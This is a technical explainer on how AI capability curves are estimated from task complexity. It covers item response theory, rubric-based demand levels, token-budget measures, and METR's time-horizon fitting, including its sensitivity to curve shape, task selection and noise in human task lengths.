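An analysis can also use the time people take on a task to predict its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) models difficulty as the sum of a trend with human time, an effect shared by related tasks, and an effect specific to that task. Two tasks that each take people an hour can therefore differ in difficulty, and this difference appears as scatter in a plot against human time alone.

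Item response theory (IRT) gives no best estimate of difficulty for a task that every model fails, because raising the difficulty parameter b always makes the failures more probable. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis for this reason. Tasks that every model solves have no best estimate either, because lowering b always makes the successes more probable. IRT is therefore least informative about the hardest tasks, where evaluators often most want to know how a curve continues.

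### Demand levels from written rubrics

Zhou and colleagues use 18 scales with written rubrics, which a judge applies to each item without knowing which models solved it. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with a description and three example items for every level. For example, the well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for reasoning about other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

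GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check the results, five people rated a sample and then worked towards a consensus. Zhou and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.86 between GPT-4o and that consensus, but they call this number an agreement index in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a rank correlation would stay high even if GPT-4o rated every item one level too high.

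A model's curve for one scale shows its accuracy at each level of that scale, using only items on which no other demand is higher. The level 3 point for natural science, for example, excludes any item that needs level 4 reasoning. The model's ability on each of the 18 scales is the level at which that scale's curve reaches 50% accuracy. Llama-3.1-405B's ability on the natural science scale was 4.3, based on about 3,785 items.

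This filter does not fully separate the scales. An item at level 2 for science can't exceed level 2 on any other scale, but an item at level 4 may also need level 4 reasoning. Other demands can therefore rise with the science level, and they may cause part of the drop in the science curve.

To test how well the demand levels predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor used the 18 levels plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. The table shows the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random item the model solved than to a random item it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

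| Basis of the prediction | Other items from the same tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Demand levels have little advantage on familiar tasks, but their performance drops less on new benchmarks. The drop from familiar tasks to new benchmarks was larger for some of the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 went from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o went from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough for the best models to fail, and they propose a second rubric that would divide the top level into levels 5 to 10 and above. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the shortage is probably worse now.

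These results support the demand levels more than they support the 18 curves, because the predictor used all the levels at once and could learn how they combine, which no single curve can show.

According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the project, *Nature* has published a later version of the paper, and the method predicts results on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. If accuracy here means the share of correct predictions, it should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting success, which would have been right for 71% of the original items for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama.

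GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the 15 models tested, so its ratings may have suited its own strengths. It was the most predictable model from the demand levels, but it was also the most predictable with the two methods that did not use its ratings, so the annotations are unlikely to be the main reason.

### The number of tokens a model needs

Wu and colleagues measure complexity by how much a model has to write before it can answer correctly. The model produces one long chain of reasoning, up to 16,000 tokens. The researchers cut it off at a series of budgets from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and ask for an answer each time. They then plot accuracy against the logarithm of the budget, divide the area under the curve by the width of the axis, and subtract the result from 1:

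C = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve) / (log 16,000 − log 1,000)

Suppose accuracy on a task is 0%, 50% and 100% at budgets of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. The two intervals are equally wide on a log scale, and their average accuracies are 25% and 75%, so the normalised area and C are both 0.5. The log scale keeps the largest budgets from dominating the result. On an ordinary scale, the interval from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens would be four times as wide as the other, and C would be 0.35.

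The measure can give the same value to very different tasks. A task with 50% accuracy at every budget also has a C of 0.5, although extra tokens don't raise its accuracy. An evaluator needs the full curve to know whether more reasoning would help.

Wu and colleagues used the new measure to rank their twelve algorithmic problems at ten sizes for each of five models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.834, against 0.836 when they ranked tasks by the length of the model's reasoning. Kendall's rank correlation was slightly higher for the new measure (0.664 against 0.650). On these problems, then, models agree about as much when tasks are ranked by length as when they are ranked by the new measure.

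The new measure did better when the prompt changed, with an average correlation of 0.913 across six prompts, against 0.875 for length. Most of this advantage came from one prompt that left out the instruction to reason step by step, where the correlation for length dropped to 0.76 while the new measure stayed at 0.93. Length did better when the prompt asked for one list item per line, at 0.89 against 0.81.

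The clearest advantage was on RuleArena, a benchmark of questions about baggage fees, basketball transactions and taxes. The average correlation between models was 0.941, compared with 0.697 for length, but the test ranked only nine groups of questions. On 200 individual problems from DeepMath, each model's average correlation with the others was only 0.46 to 0.55. The correlations with GPT-4o's difficulty labels were close to zero.

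Agreement between models shows that a measure is repeatable, but not that it predicts failure on new tasks or for new kinds of model. Wu and colleagues also tested their measure by training a small model on easier problems first. The model reached 48.3% accuracy on types of problem left out of training when they ordered the problems by the measure, compared with 45.4% when they ordered them by length. With only three training runs per method and standard deviations of 4 to 5 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

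### The circularity problem

If difficulty is calculated from the results of the models under test, their accuracy will fall as difficulty rises even when the difficulty values are meaningless. Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The evaluator counts how many of the five failed each question, calls that its difficulty, and plots the accuracy of one of them against it. On average, that model's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for each additional failure, from 100% on questions that no model failed to 0% on questions that all five failed.

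| Models that failed the question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one of the five | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a sixth coin-tossing model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The five models produce a perfect downward line even though all the questions are equally hard. The model that was not used to set the difficulties produces a flat line, which is the correct result.

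More models make this error smaller. With 4,000 coin-tossing models, almost every question would have between 1,900 and 2,100 failures, so the line would fall only from about 52.5% to 47.5%. A large pool helps less if the models are related, because models that share training data or a base model tend to fail on the same questions. A thousand variants of one model may behave like only a few independent models. Wu and colleagues found that rankings tended to agree more closely within a family of models than between families.

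Zhang and colleagues' method calculates question difficulty and model competence from each other. A question's difficulty score rises when competent models fail it, and a model's competence score rises when it solves difficult questions. The method repeatedly updates each set of scores from the other until both converge on a unique solution. These scores are consistent with the table of results, but the same questions may not be hard for other models.

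The mix of models in the pool also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues found that scores from models of many sizes agreed with human judges on 90% of pairs, but scores from models of similar size agreed on only 39% to 64%. With a pool of large models, 58% of the questions came out as too easy to tell apart, while with pools of small or medium models, over 30% came out as impossible.

To keep chance results from distorting the curve, the standard approach is to estimate difficulty from one set of solvers and plot the curve for another. Kordi and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate difficulty. Qwen3's accuracy still fell consistently across ten bins of increasing difficulty, so the scores reflect more than chance results from the original models. However, the thousands of models used for the estimates probably include earlier Qwen models, so a model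 family with different training would be a stricter test.

An evaluator with only one family of models can calibrate difficulty on one set of runs and plot the results of a fresh set. This removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of quirks that the models share.

To test whether a model's ability on some tasks predicts its results on others, an evaluator can estimate the ability from half the items, predict the model's accuracy on the rest, and compare the prediction with the actual accuracy. The held-out items still need difficulty values from other solvers, because ordinary IRT can't assign a value to an item that nobody has attempted. Human times and rubric levels avoid this problem because they don't depend on the tested models' answers. This independence is Zhou and colleagues' main argument for rubrics over IRT.

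### When IRT estimates are reliable

IRT needs many solvers, even when they are independent. Under the one-parameter model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is at least 2/√n, where n is the number of models that attempted it. With 30 models this minimum is 0.37, enough to change a prediction of 50% to 41% or 59%. With 4,400 independent models it is 0.03. Adding items doesn't reduce this error, because each new item has its own unknown difficulty.

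Psychologists developed the standard tools for item response theory for tests with many people and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks usually have few models and thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation tools under 18,000 conditions, using simulated data based on six language-model benchmarks, for which they knew the true values. Some classical tools became too slow or failed to run on large benchmarks. Faster tools could handle the size, but their item values and model rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities in real collections of models often do not follow one, because the collections contain clusters of similar systems.

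*Lost in Benchmarks?* used a neural-network method to argue that many benchmarks separate the top models poorly. That analysis gave a single best estimate of each model's ability and each item's difficulty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* extends the method to estimate the uncertainty around each value, which an evaluator needs to tell a real difference between two items from noise.

IRT values can also go out of date. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT to more than 5,000 safety questions answered by 192 models, and they warn that future models will need a new calibration. The ranking of questions by difficulty may change less than the values. When Zhang and colleagues removed 15 of their 30 models at random, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.94 on average. But random removal leaves the same kinds of model in the pool, so it is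 a milder test than adding a new generation of models.

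## Fitting a curve to scored attempts

Once every task has a complexity value, the evaluator runs the model and records each attempt as a pass or a fail. The evaluator then turns those records into a curve, either by averaging the results of similar tasks or by choosing a formula and adjusting it to fit the results. At the hard end, where a strong model has few failures, the choice between them can change the estimate by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

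### Averaging within bins

The simplest curve plots the share of successes in each bin. With few tasks in a bin, chance can move that share a long way. A standard 95% interval for an accuracy of p on n tasks is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 10 of the 20 tasks in a bin, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many tasks.

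The formula is unreliable when a model passes nearly all or nearly none of the tasks. For a model that passes all 20, it gives an interval of zero width, even though a model with a true success rate of 86% would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100% in this case and is the better choice near the top or bottom of a curve.

Wider bins hold more tasks but show less detail. The table assumes 230 tasks spread evenly, on a log scale, from one second to 20 hours of human time, a range of about 16 doublings.

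| Range of human time in each bin | Number of bins | Tasks per bin | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 16 | 14 | ±26 points |
| Factor of 4 | 8 | 29 | ±18 points |
| Factor of 16 | 4 | 58 | ±13 points |

A bin that runs from 1 hour to 16 hours can combine tasks a model usually solves with tasks it usually fails. The bin's average success rate then depends heavily on where in the bin the tasks lie. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* used bins covering a factor of 4 and reduced this problem by plotting each point at the average human time of the attempts in the bin rather than at the bin's centre.

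Running each task several times adds less information than the number of attempts suggests, because a model tends to get the same result each time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts across METR's data all succeeded or all failed, whereas a fitted curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

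Suppose a bin has 20 tasks with six attempts at each. Putting all 120 attempts into the formula gives an interval of plus or minus 9 points. If the six attempts at each task always agree, the correct interval is still plus or minus 22 points, because the five extra attempts at each task add no information.

### METR's logistic curve

A fitted formula uses all the tasks at once, so it gives a more precise curve than bins do if its shape is roughly right. The most closely examined example is the curve behind METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from one-second operations to projects that take a person more than 20 hours. The tasks fall into about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. METR usually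 runs a model six or eight times on each task.

METR assumes that success follows a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of human time:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% point, and β is the slope. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β. If a model has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, its odds on a two-hour task are 2 to 1 with a slope of 1 and about 2.6 to 1 with a slope of 0.6.

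For each model separately, METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. This means maximising the following sum over all tasks:

Σ w × [S × ln P + (1 − S) × ln(1 − P)]

S is the share of attempts at the task that succeeded, so extra attempts don't give a task extra weight. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting the family as 16 tasks and counting it as one. Removing the weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%.

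To calculate a confidence interval, METR uses a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. It draws task families with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, recalculates the weights and fits the curve again. The spread of the resulting values of h gives the interval. Sampling by family matters because results on similar tasks tend to be correlated, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

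The bootstrap treats every human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times makes the intervals 14% wider.

### Time horizons at other success rates

Setting P to a chosen success rate p and solving for t gives the task length at which the model should reach that rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the term in brackets is 1, so t equals h. At 80% the term is 1/4. If h is 12 hours, the 80% point is about 1 hour 11 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and 3 hours with a slope of 1. Two models with the same 50% point can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they can complete reliably.

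The slope matters even more at higher success rates. With h still at 12 hours, the 99% point is about 20 seconds for a slope of 0.6 and just over 7 minutes for a slope of 1. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How better results can lower the 50% point

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note from March 2026, METR tested how much its estimates depend on the form of the curve. It used results from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that then had the longest time horizon, at about 12 hours. METR changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% point fell from 12 hours to 9.

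This happens because the fit penalizes surprising failures heavily. A failure on a task with predicted success P adds a penalty of −ln(1 − P), which is 0.7 if the curve predicted 50%, 3.9 if it predicted 98%, and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. A logistic curve quickly approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, so a few careless failures on trivial tasks add a lot to the total penalty. The only way to reduce their penalties is to lower the predictions for short tasks, and with just two adjustable numbers, that means flattening the whole curve.

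Removing the careless failures can make the curve steeper. METR's figures for the altered data imply a slope of roughly 0.95, up from about 0.6. The table compares curves with these two slopes.

| Human time | Fit to real results (h = 12, slope 0.6) | Fit to improved results (h = 9, slope 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
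| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours. The steeper curve is higher for tasks shorter than that, as it should be for better results, but lower for longer tasks. It therefore reaches 50% at a shorter task length, even though the model's results on long tasks are the same in both datasets.

The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so results on very short tasks can move the right-hand side of the curve. Many failures on tasks of 20, 40 and 80 hours would hold it in place. Only Opus 4.6's 50% point fell substantially in this test, probably because it was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

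The 80% point almost doubled to more than 2 hours, as it should for an improved model. Reporting only the 50% point would make the improved model look worse.

### Floors and ceilings

One remedy for careless failures is to let the curve level off below 100%. With a ceiling d, and a floor c for guessing as in the three-parameter IRT model, the curve becomes

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If the curve fitted to a multiple-choice test leaves out the floor, lucky guesses on hard items flatten it, just as careless failures on easy items do. A program that has to pass a set of checks is much harder to guess, so a floor of zero is reasonable for most of METR's tasks.

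When a formula has a floor or ceiling, h is not exactly the 50% point. With a floor of 0.25 and no ceiling, accuracy reaches 50% at h × 2^(1/β), which is twice h when the slope is 1. If one study reports h and another reports the 50% point, the two numbers are therefore not directly comparable.

METR tried a ceiling of 0.995. This is consistent with research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts, though METR says it did not consider the exact value carefully. The ceiling hardly changes the predictions, but it limits the penalty for a single failure to 5.3, however easy the task.

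The ceiling is hard to estimate from the data. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on easy tasks has a 37% chance of passing 100 of them in a row, and a 5% chance of passing 300. An evaluator with a few dozen easy tasks therefore can't tell a ceiling of 99% from one of 100%, and should fit the curve with several ceilings to see how much the 50% point changes.

### Alternative shapes

METR also fitted ten other kinds of curve to the same results.

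| Method | How it differs from the standard fit |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | All models have the same slope, and each keeps its own 50% point |
| Ceiling with linked attempts | Attempts at one task share a success rate that can differ from the curve's prediction |
| Cauchy curve | Predictions approach 0% and 100% much more slowly ("thick tails") |
| Weibull curve | Failure is like a death in a survival study, with a risk that can change as the task goes on |
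| Least squares (logistic or Cauchy) | The fit minimises squared errors, which reduces the influence of surprising results |
| Monotone spline | A flexible smooth curve that can only fall |
| Isotonic regression | The best-fitting sequence that never rises, with no formula |
| Local regression | A separate straight-line fit around each point, which can rise or fall |
| Rolling average | The average result on tasks within a factor of 2 in length |

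Thick-tailed curves and least squares both penalize careless failures less than the standard fit does. Five units from its midpoint, a logistic curve predicts 99.3% success and a Cauchy curve predicts 94%, so a failure there is much more likely under the Cauchy curve. With squared errors, the penalty for failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success is four times the penalty for failing one with a predicted 50% chance, compared with ten times in the standard fit.

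For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% point and 2 at the 80% point. Compared with the standard fit, most methods lowered the 50% point, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% point, by up to 100%, which suggests that the standard fit was too flat for this model. Other models' estimates generally changed less. The alternative estimates stayed within the published confidence intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring because the intervals are so wide.

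To find out which shape predicts best, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared its predictions with the model's results on the missing family. The shared slope did best on both measures of error. Predictions also kept improving as METR pulled each model's slope more strongly towards the average, and pulling all the way would give every model the same slope. A separate slope for each model adds more noise than information, at least with about 230 tasks.

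With a shared slope, the 80% point is the same fraction of the 50% point for every model. METR's shared-slope figures for Opus 4.6 work out at about 8 hours 20 minutes for the 50% point and 1 hour 36 minutes for the 80% point, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. An evaluator who shares the slope therefore can't use the gap between the two points to tell which models are more reliable. The test on missing families also gives little evidence about tasks longer than any in the suite, where the curves differ most.

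In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found further support for a shared slope, using 26 models and METR's 228 tasks. It divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The shared slope predicted better than separate slopes by eleven of twelve scoring methods. A flexible falling curve, shared by all the models and shifted according to each model's ability, did better still by all twelve.

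That curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for models. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A logistic curve can't reproduce the flat region. The flexible curve's gain in accuracy came mostly from models released around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two curves are nearly the same, so the flexible one does little to resolve the uncertainty about the longest time horizons.

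The flexible version changes the estimated time horizons in minutes more than it changes how models compare. It gives each model an ability score on a scale with no units, and after rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published time horizons with an R² of 0.996.

### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a penalty that made all its curves slightly too flat. The penalty was a form of regularisation, a common way to keep a fit from producing extreme values. METR's code multiplied the sum it was maximising by 10 and then subtracted β², so a steeper slope had to fit the results noticeably better to be selected. METR had no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, and it removed the effect by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000.

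The mistake flattened the fitted curves, which moved the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models and shorter tasks for weak ones. A strong model solves most of the suite, so its results fix the curve at a level somewhere above 50%, and a flatter curve doesn't fall to 50% until the tasks are longer. A weak model's results fix the curve below 50%, so a flatter curve reaches 50% only at shorter tasks.

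The penalty therefore exaggerated the difference between old and new models. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% points by up to 20% and generally raised 80% points.

Many statistical packages add a penalty of this kind by default. A quick check is to refit the curve with a much weaker penalty and see whether the 50% point moves.

### Results that depend on a few tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and a developer may have trained a model on it, so METR recalculated the time horizons using only private tasks. Most models' 50% points rose or fell by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

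Almost all of that drop came from the suite's five tasks, all public, from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench problems involve making a program as fast or as accurate as possible, and Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work in general. METR concludes that the scores are probably genuine and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about a part of the range with only 14 tasks, where one or two more successes would noticeably raise a time horizon.

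Changing the suite can also shift the estimates for unchanged models. For the January 2026 suite, introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Together, the changes in the estimates shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

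### Where the tasks run out

To locate a model's 50% point, a suite needs easier tasks that the model mostly solves and harder tasks that it mostly fails. The newsletter Understanding AI calls this bracketing the model's capabilities. If a model solves every task, the best-fitting h is infinite, for the same reason that IRT has no best estimate of difficulty for a task that every model fails.

With its January 2026 suite, METR tried to restore the upper bracket by raising the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26, so the position of most of these tasks on the horizontal axis is uncertain.

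Opus 4.6 appeared a few weeks later, and the suite was already too easy for it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The estimate for the model was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advises against taking the 12 hours literally.

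The interval is lopsided because many successes on tasks of a few hours rule out a very short time horizon, while only a few failures on long tasks rule out a very long one. Each bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the task families on average. When the omitted families contain most of the failures on long tasks, the resample has few failures left to bring the curve down, and the fitted 50% point can land far beyond the longest task.

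By May 2026 METR could give little more than a lower bound for the strongest model it had tested. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its public chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

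Other suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, tested how well an OpenAI model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, which made an S-shaped fit less appropriate. The paper estimates a time horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. A range is more useful than a single figure when the curve barely reaches 50% within the data.

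METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026. The update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

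Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, but the longest tasks in the January suite take less than 30, so a figure like that on this suite could only have come from extending the curve past the data.

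Some of the new tasks call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A curve fitted to tasks that a computer can check does not estimate success on work like this, even when the work would take a person the same number of hours.

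## How errors in the complexity measure distort the curve

The fitting methods described so far treat every task's complexity value as exact, but real values contain errors that change the shape of the curve as well as its precision. Some errors are random and can be reduced by timing more people. For example, if only one person was timed on a task, that person may have had a slow day. Other errors arise because the measure leaves out something that affects success, such as the kind of work a task involves. More timings don't reduce these errors, because even ten accurate timings of a cybersecurity task don't show how well the model performs on such work.

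### What random error does

Random errors make some tasks look longer and others shorter, but they don't cancel out at the ends of the range. If a suite has few very long tasks, many of those recorded as very long are really shorter tasks with overestimated lengths. A strong model passes them and looks stronger than it is. At the other end, many tasks recorded as very short are really longer, so a weak model fails them and looks weaker than it is.

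Normal distributions make it possible to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose the true log lengths of the tasks have mean m and variance T, and the measure adds independent noise with variance V. The share of the variation in recorded lengths that is real is then

k = T / (T + V)

Tasks with a recorded log length of x have true log lengths that average m + k(x − m), which is closer to the overall mean m than x is. The variance of these true log lengths is kV.

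Now let the model's chance of success on a task of true log length d be Φ((a − d)/w). Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shape close to the logistic, a is the true 50% point, and w is the width, which is larger for a flatter curve. Averaging this over all the tasks that share a recorded value x gives another normal curve:

P(x) = Φ( (a − m − k(x − m)) / √(w² + kV) )

The chance is 50% where the top of the fraction is zero, so

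apparent 50% point = m + (a − m)/k

apparent width = √(w² + kV) / k

Because k is less than 1, the error moves every 50% point away from the mean, and the apparent width is always larger than the true width.

For example, let m = 0, T = 4, V = 1 and w = 1, with task lengths expressed as natural logarithms of hours. The typical task then takes one hour, and k is 0.8. The table shows three models with true 50% points at −2, 0 and 2.

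| Model | True 50% point | Apparent 50% point | True 80% point | Apparent 80% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 min | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.2 min |
| Average | 1 h | 1 h | 26 min | 15 min |
| Strong | 7 h 23 min | 12 h 11 min | 3 h 11 min | 2 h 58 min |

Noise in the complexity measure moves the strong model's 50% point from 2 to 2.5 on the natural-log scale, which overstates the task length by 65%. Its 80% point is understated by only 7%, because the outward shift and the flattening of the curve nearly cancel there. The average model's 50% point is correct, but flattening alone understates its 80% point by 43%. The strong model's true 50% point is 55 times as long as the weak model's, but the noise makes it look 148 times as long.

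Adding more tasks with equally noisy lengths doesn't reduce this distortion. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

### How noisy METR's task lengths are

In March 2026, METR estimated the noise in its own task lengths. For timings, it used tasks that several people had completed and measured how far each person's time was from the task's average. For researchers' guesses, it used tasks whose lengths had been guessed before people were timed on them. It found that 80% of single timings were within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of guesses were within a factor of 4. In natural logarithms, the standard deviations are 0.78 and 1.05, so the V of 1 in the worked example lies between the values for a single timing and a guess.

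Averaging four timings of each task halves the standard deviation to 0.39, and 80% of the averages should then be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length. But METR staff, commenting on Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, say that there are often only 0 to 2 timings per task. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's value because valid timings were missing.

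Guesses are more common for long tasks, which is one reason Cotra gives for the newest models' estimates being noisier than those of 2025. METR's figure for the noise in guesses may also be too low for these tasks, because it comes from tasks that someone eventually completed, and tasks that nobody completed are probably harder to guess.

The errors aren't exactly normal either. Korenblit, a data science student, reanalysed METR's raw timings and found that their logarithms had a longer tail towards slow times and more extreme values than a normal distribution would have. A Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme values, fitted better. The formulas above therefore show the direction and rough size of the distortion, but they can't be used to correct a published number.

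The worked example's figures probably exaggerate the problem for most of METR's models. In the example, tasks become rarer as their lengths move away from one hour in either direction, whereas METR's suite is spread over about 16 doublings of length. In the middle of an evenly spread suite, overestimates of shorter tasks and underestimates of longer ones roughly balance, but near the upper end they don't. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% point is 12 hours, and the suite's 30-hour limit is only 2.5 times as long, a gap smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in a guess of task length. This fits METR's finding that noise made little difference to the 50% points of models before Opus 4.5.

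### Correcting for random error

METR can't remove the noise from its task lengths, but it can add more and see how the curve changes. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) applies this idea in three steps.

1. Add random noise to the recorded lengths. METR measured the amount as a multiple, λ, of the noise it believed was already there, and made 200 noisy copies of the data for each value of λ.
2. Fit the usual curve to every copy, and find how the 50% point changes with λ. METR assumed that it is multiplied by e^(βλ) and estimated β.
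3. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, which stands for no noise at all. The corrected 50% point is the original multiplied by e^(−β).

For example, if doubling the noise (λ = 1) raises a 50% point by 57% on average, the correction divides the original by 1.57, which lowers it by 36%.

With normal distributions, this extrapolation recovers the 50% point exactly. The apparent log value is m + (a − m)(1 + (1 + λ)V/T), which is linear in λ. In the worked example, it is 3 with doubled noise and 2.5 with the original noise, so the line reaches the true value of 2 at λ = −1. The 80% point doesn't follow a straight line, so extrapolating from the same two noise levels would remove only about a quarter of its error.

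METR applied the method to Opus 4.6 with several kinds of curve.

| Curve | Corrected 50% point | Change | Corrected 80% point | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with a ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

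When METR used only private tasks, the correction lowered the standard logistic's estimate by 26%. METR puts the likely reduction for that curve at 25% to 40%. The correction also narrowed the gap between the methods' 50% points from a factor of about 1.4 to 1.15, so noise in the task lengths may explain much of the disagreement between curves.

The correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, 95% of the results for Opus 4.6 fell between no change and a 150% increase, which is consistent with a correction of anywhere from 0% to −60%. The method also relies on knowing the original noise level and on the trend continuing into a region with no data. With a local regression, the curves for some noisy copies of the data never crossed 50%, so METR could not calculate a corrected 50% point.

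A cruder check is to cap the task lengths. METR counted every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, reasoning that several tasks really do take at least that long. Recent models' 50% points fell by 10% to 15%, but some stayed above 8 hours. Older models' changed less. This suggests that a few greatly overestimated tasks are not the main cause of the long time horizons. But the cap doesn't correct a 2-hour task recorded as 6 hours, so it can't rule out a larger error.

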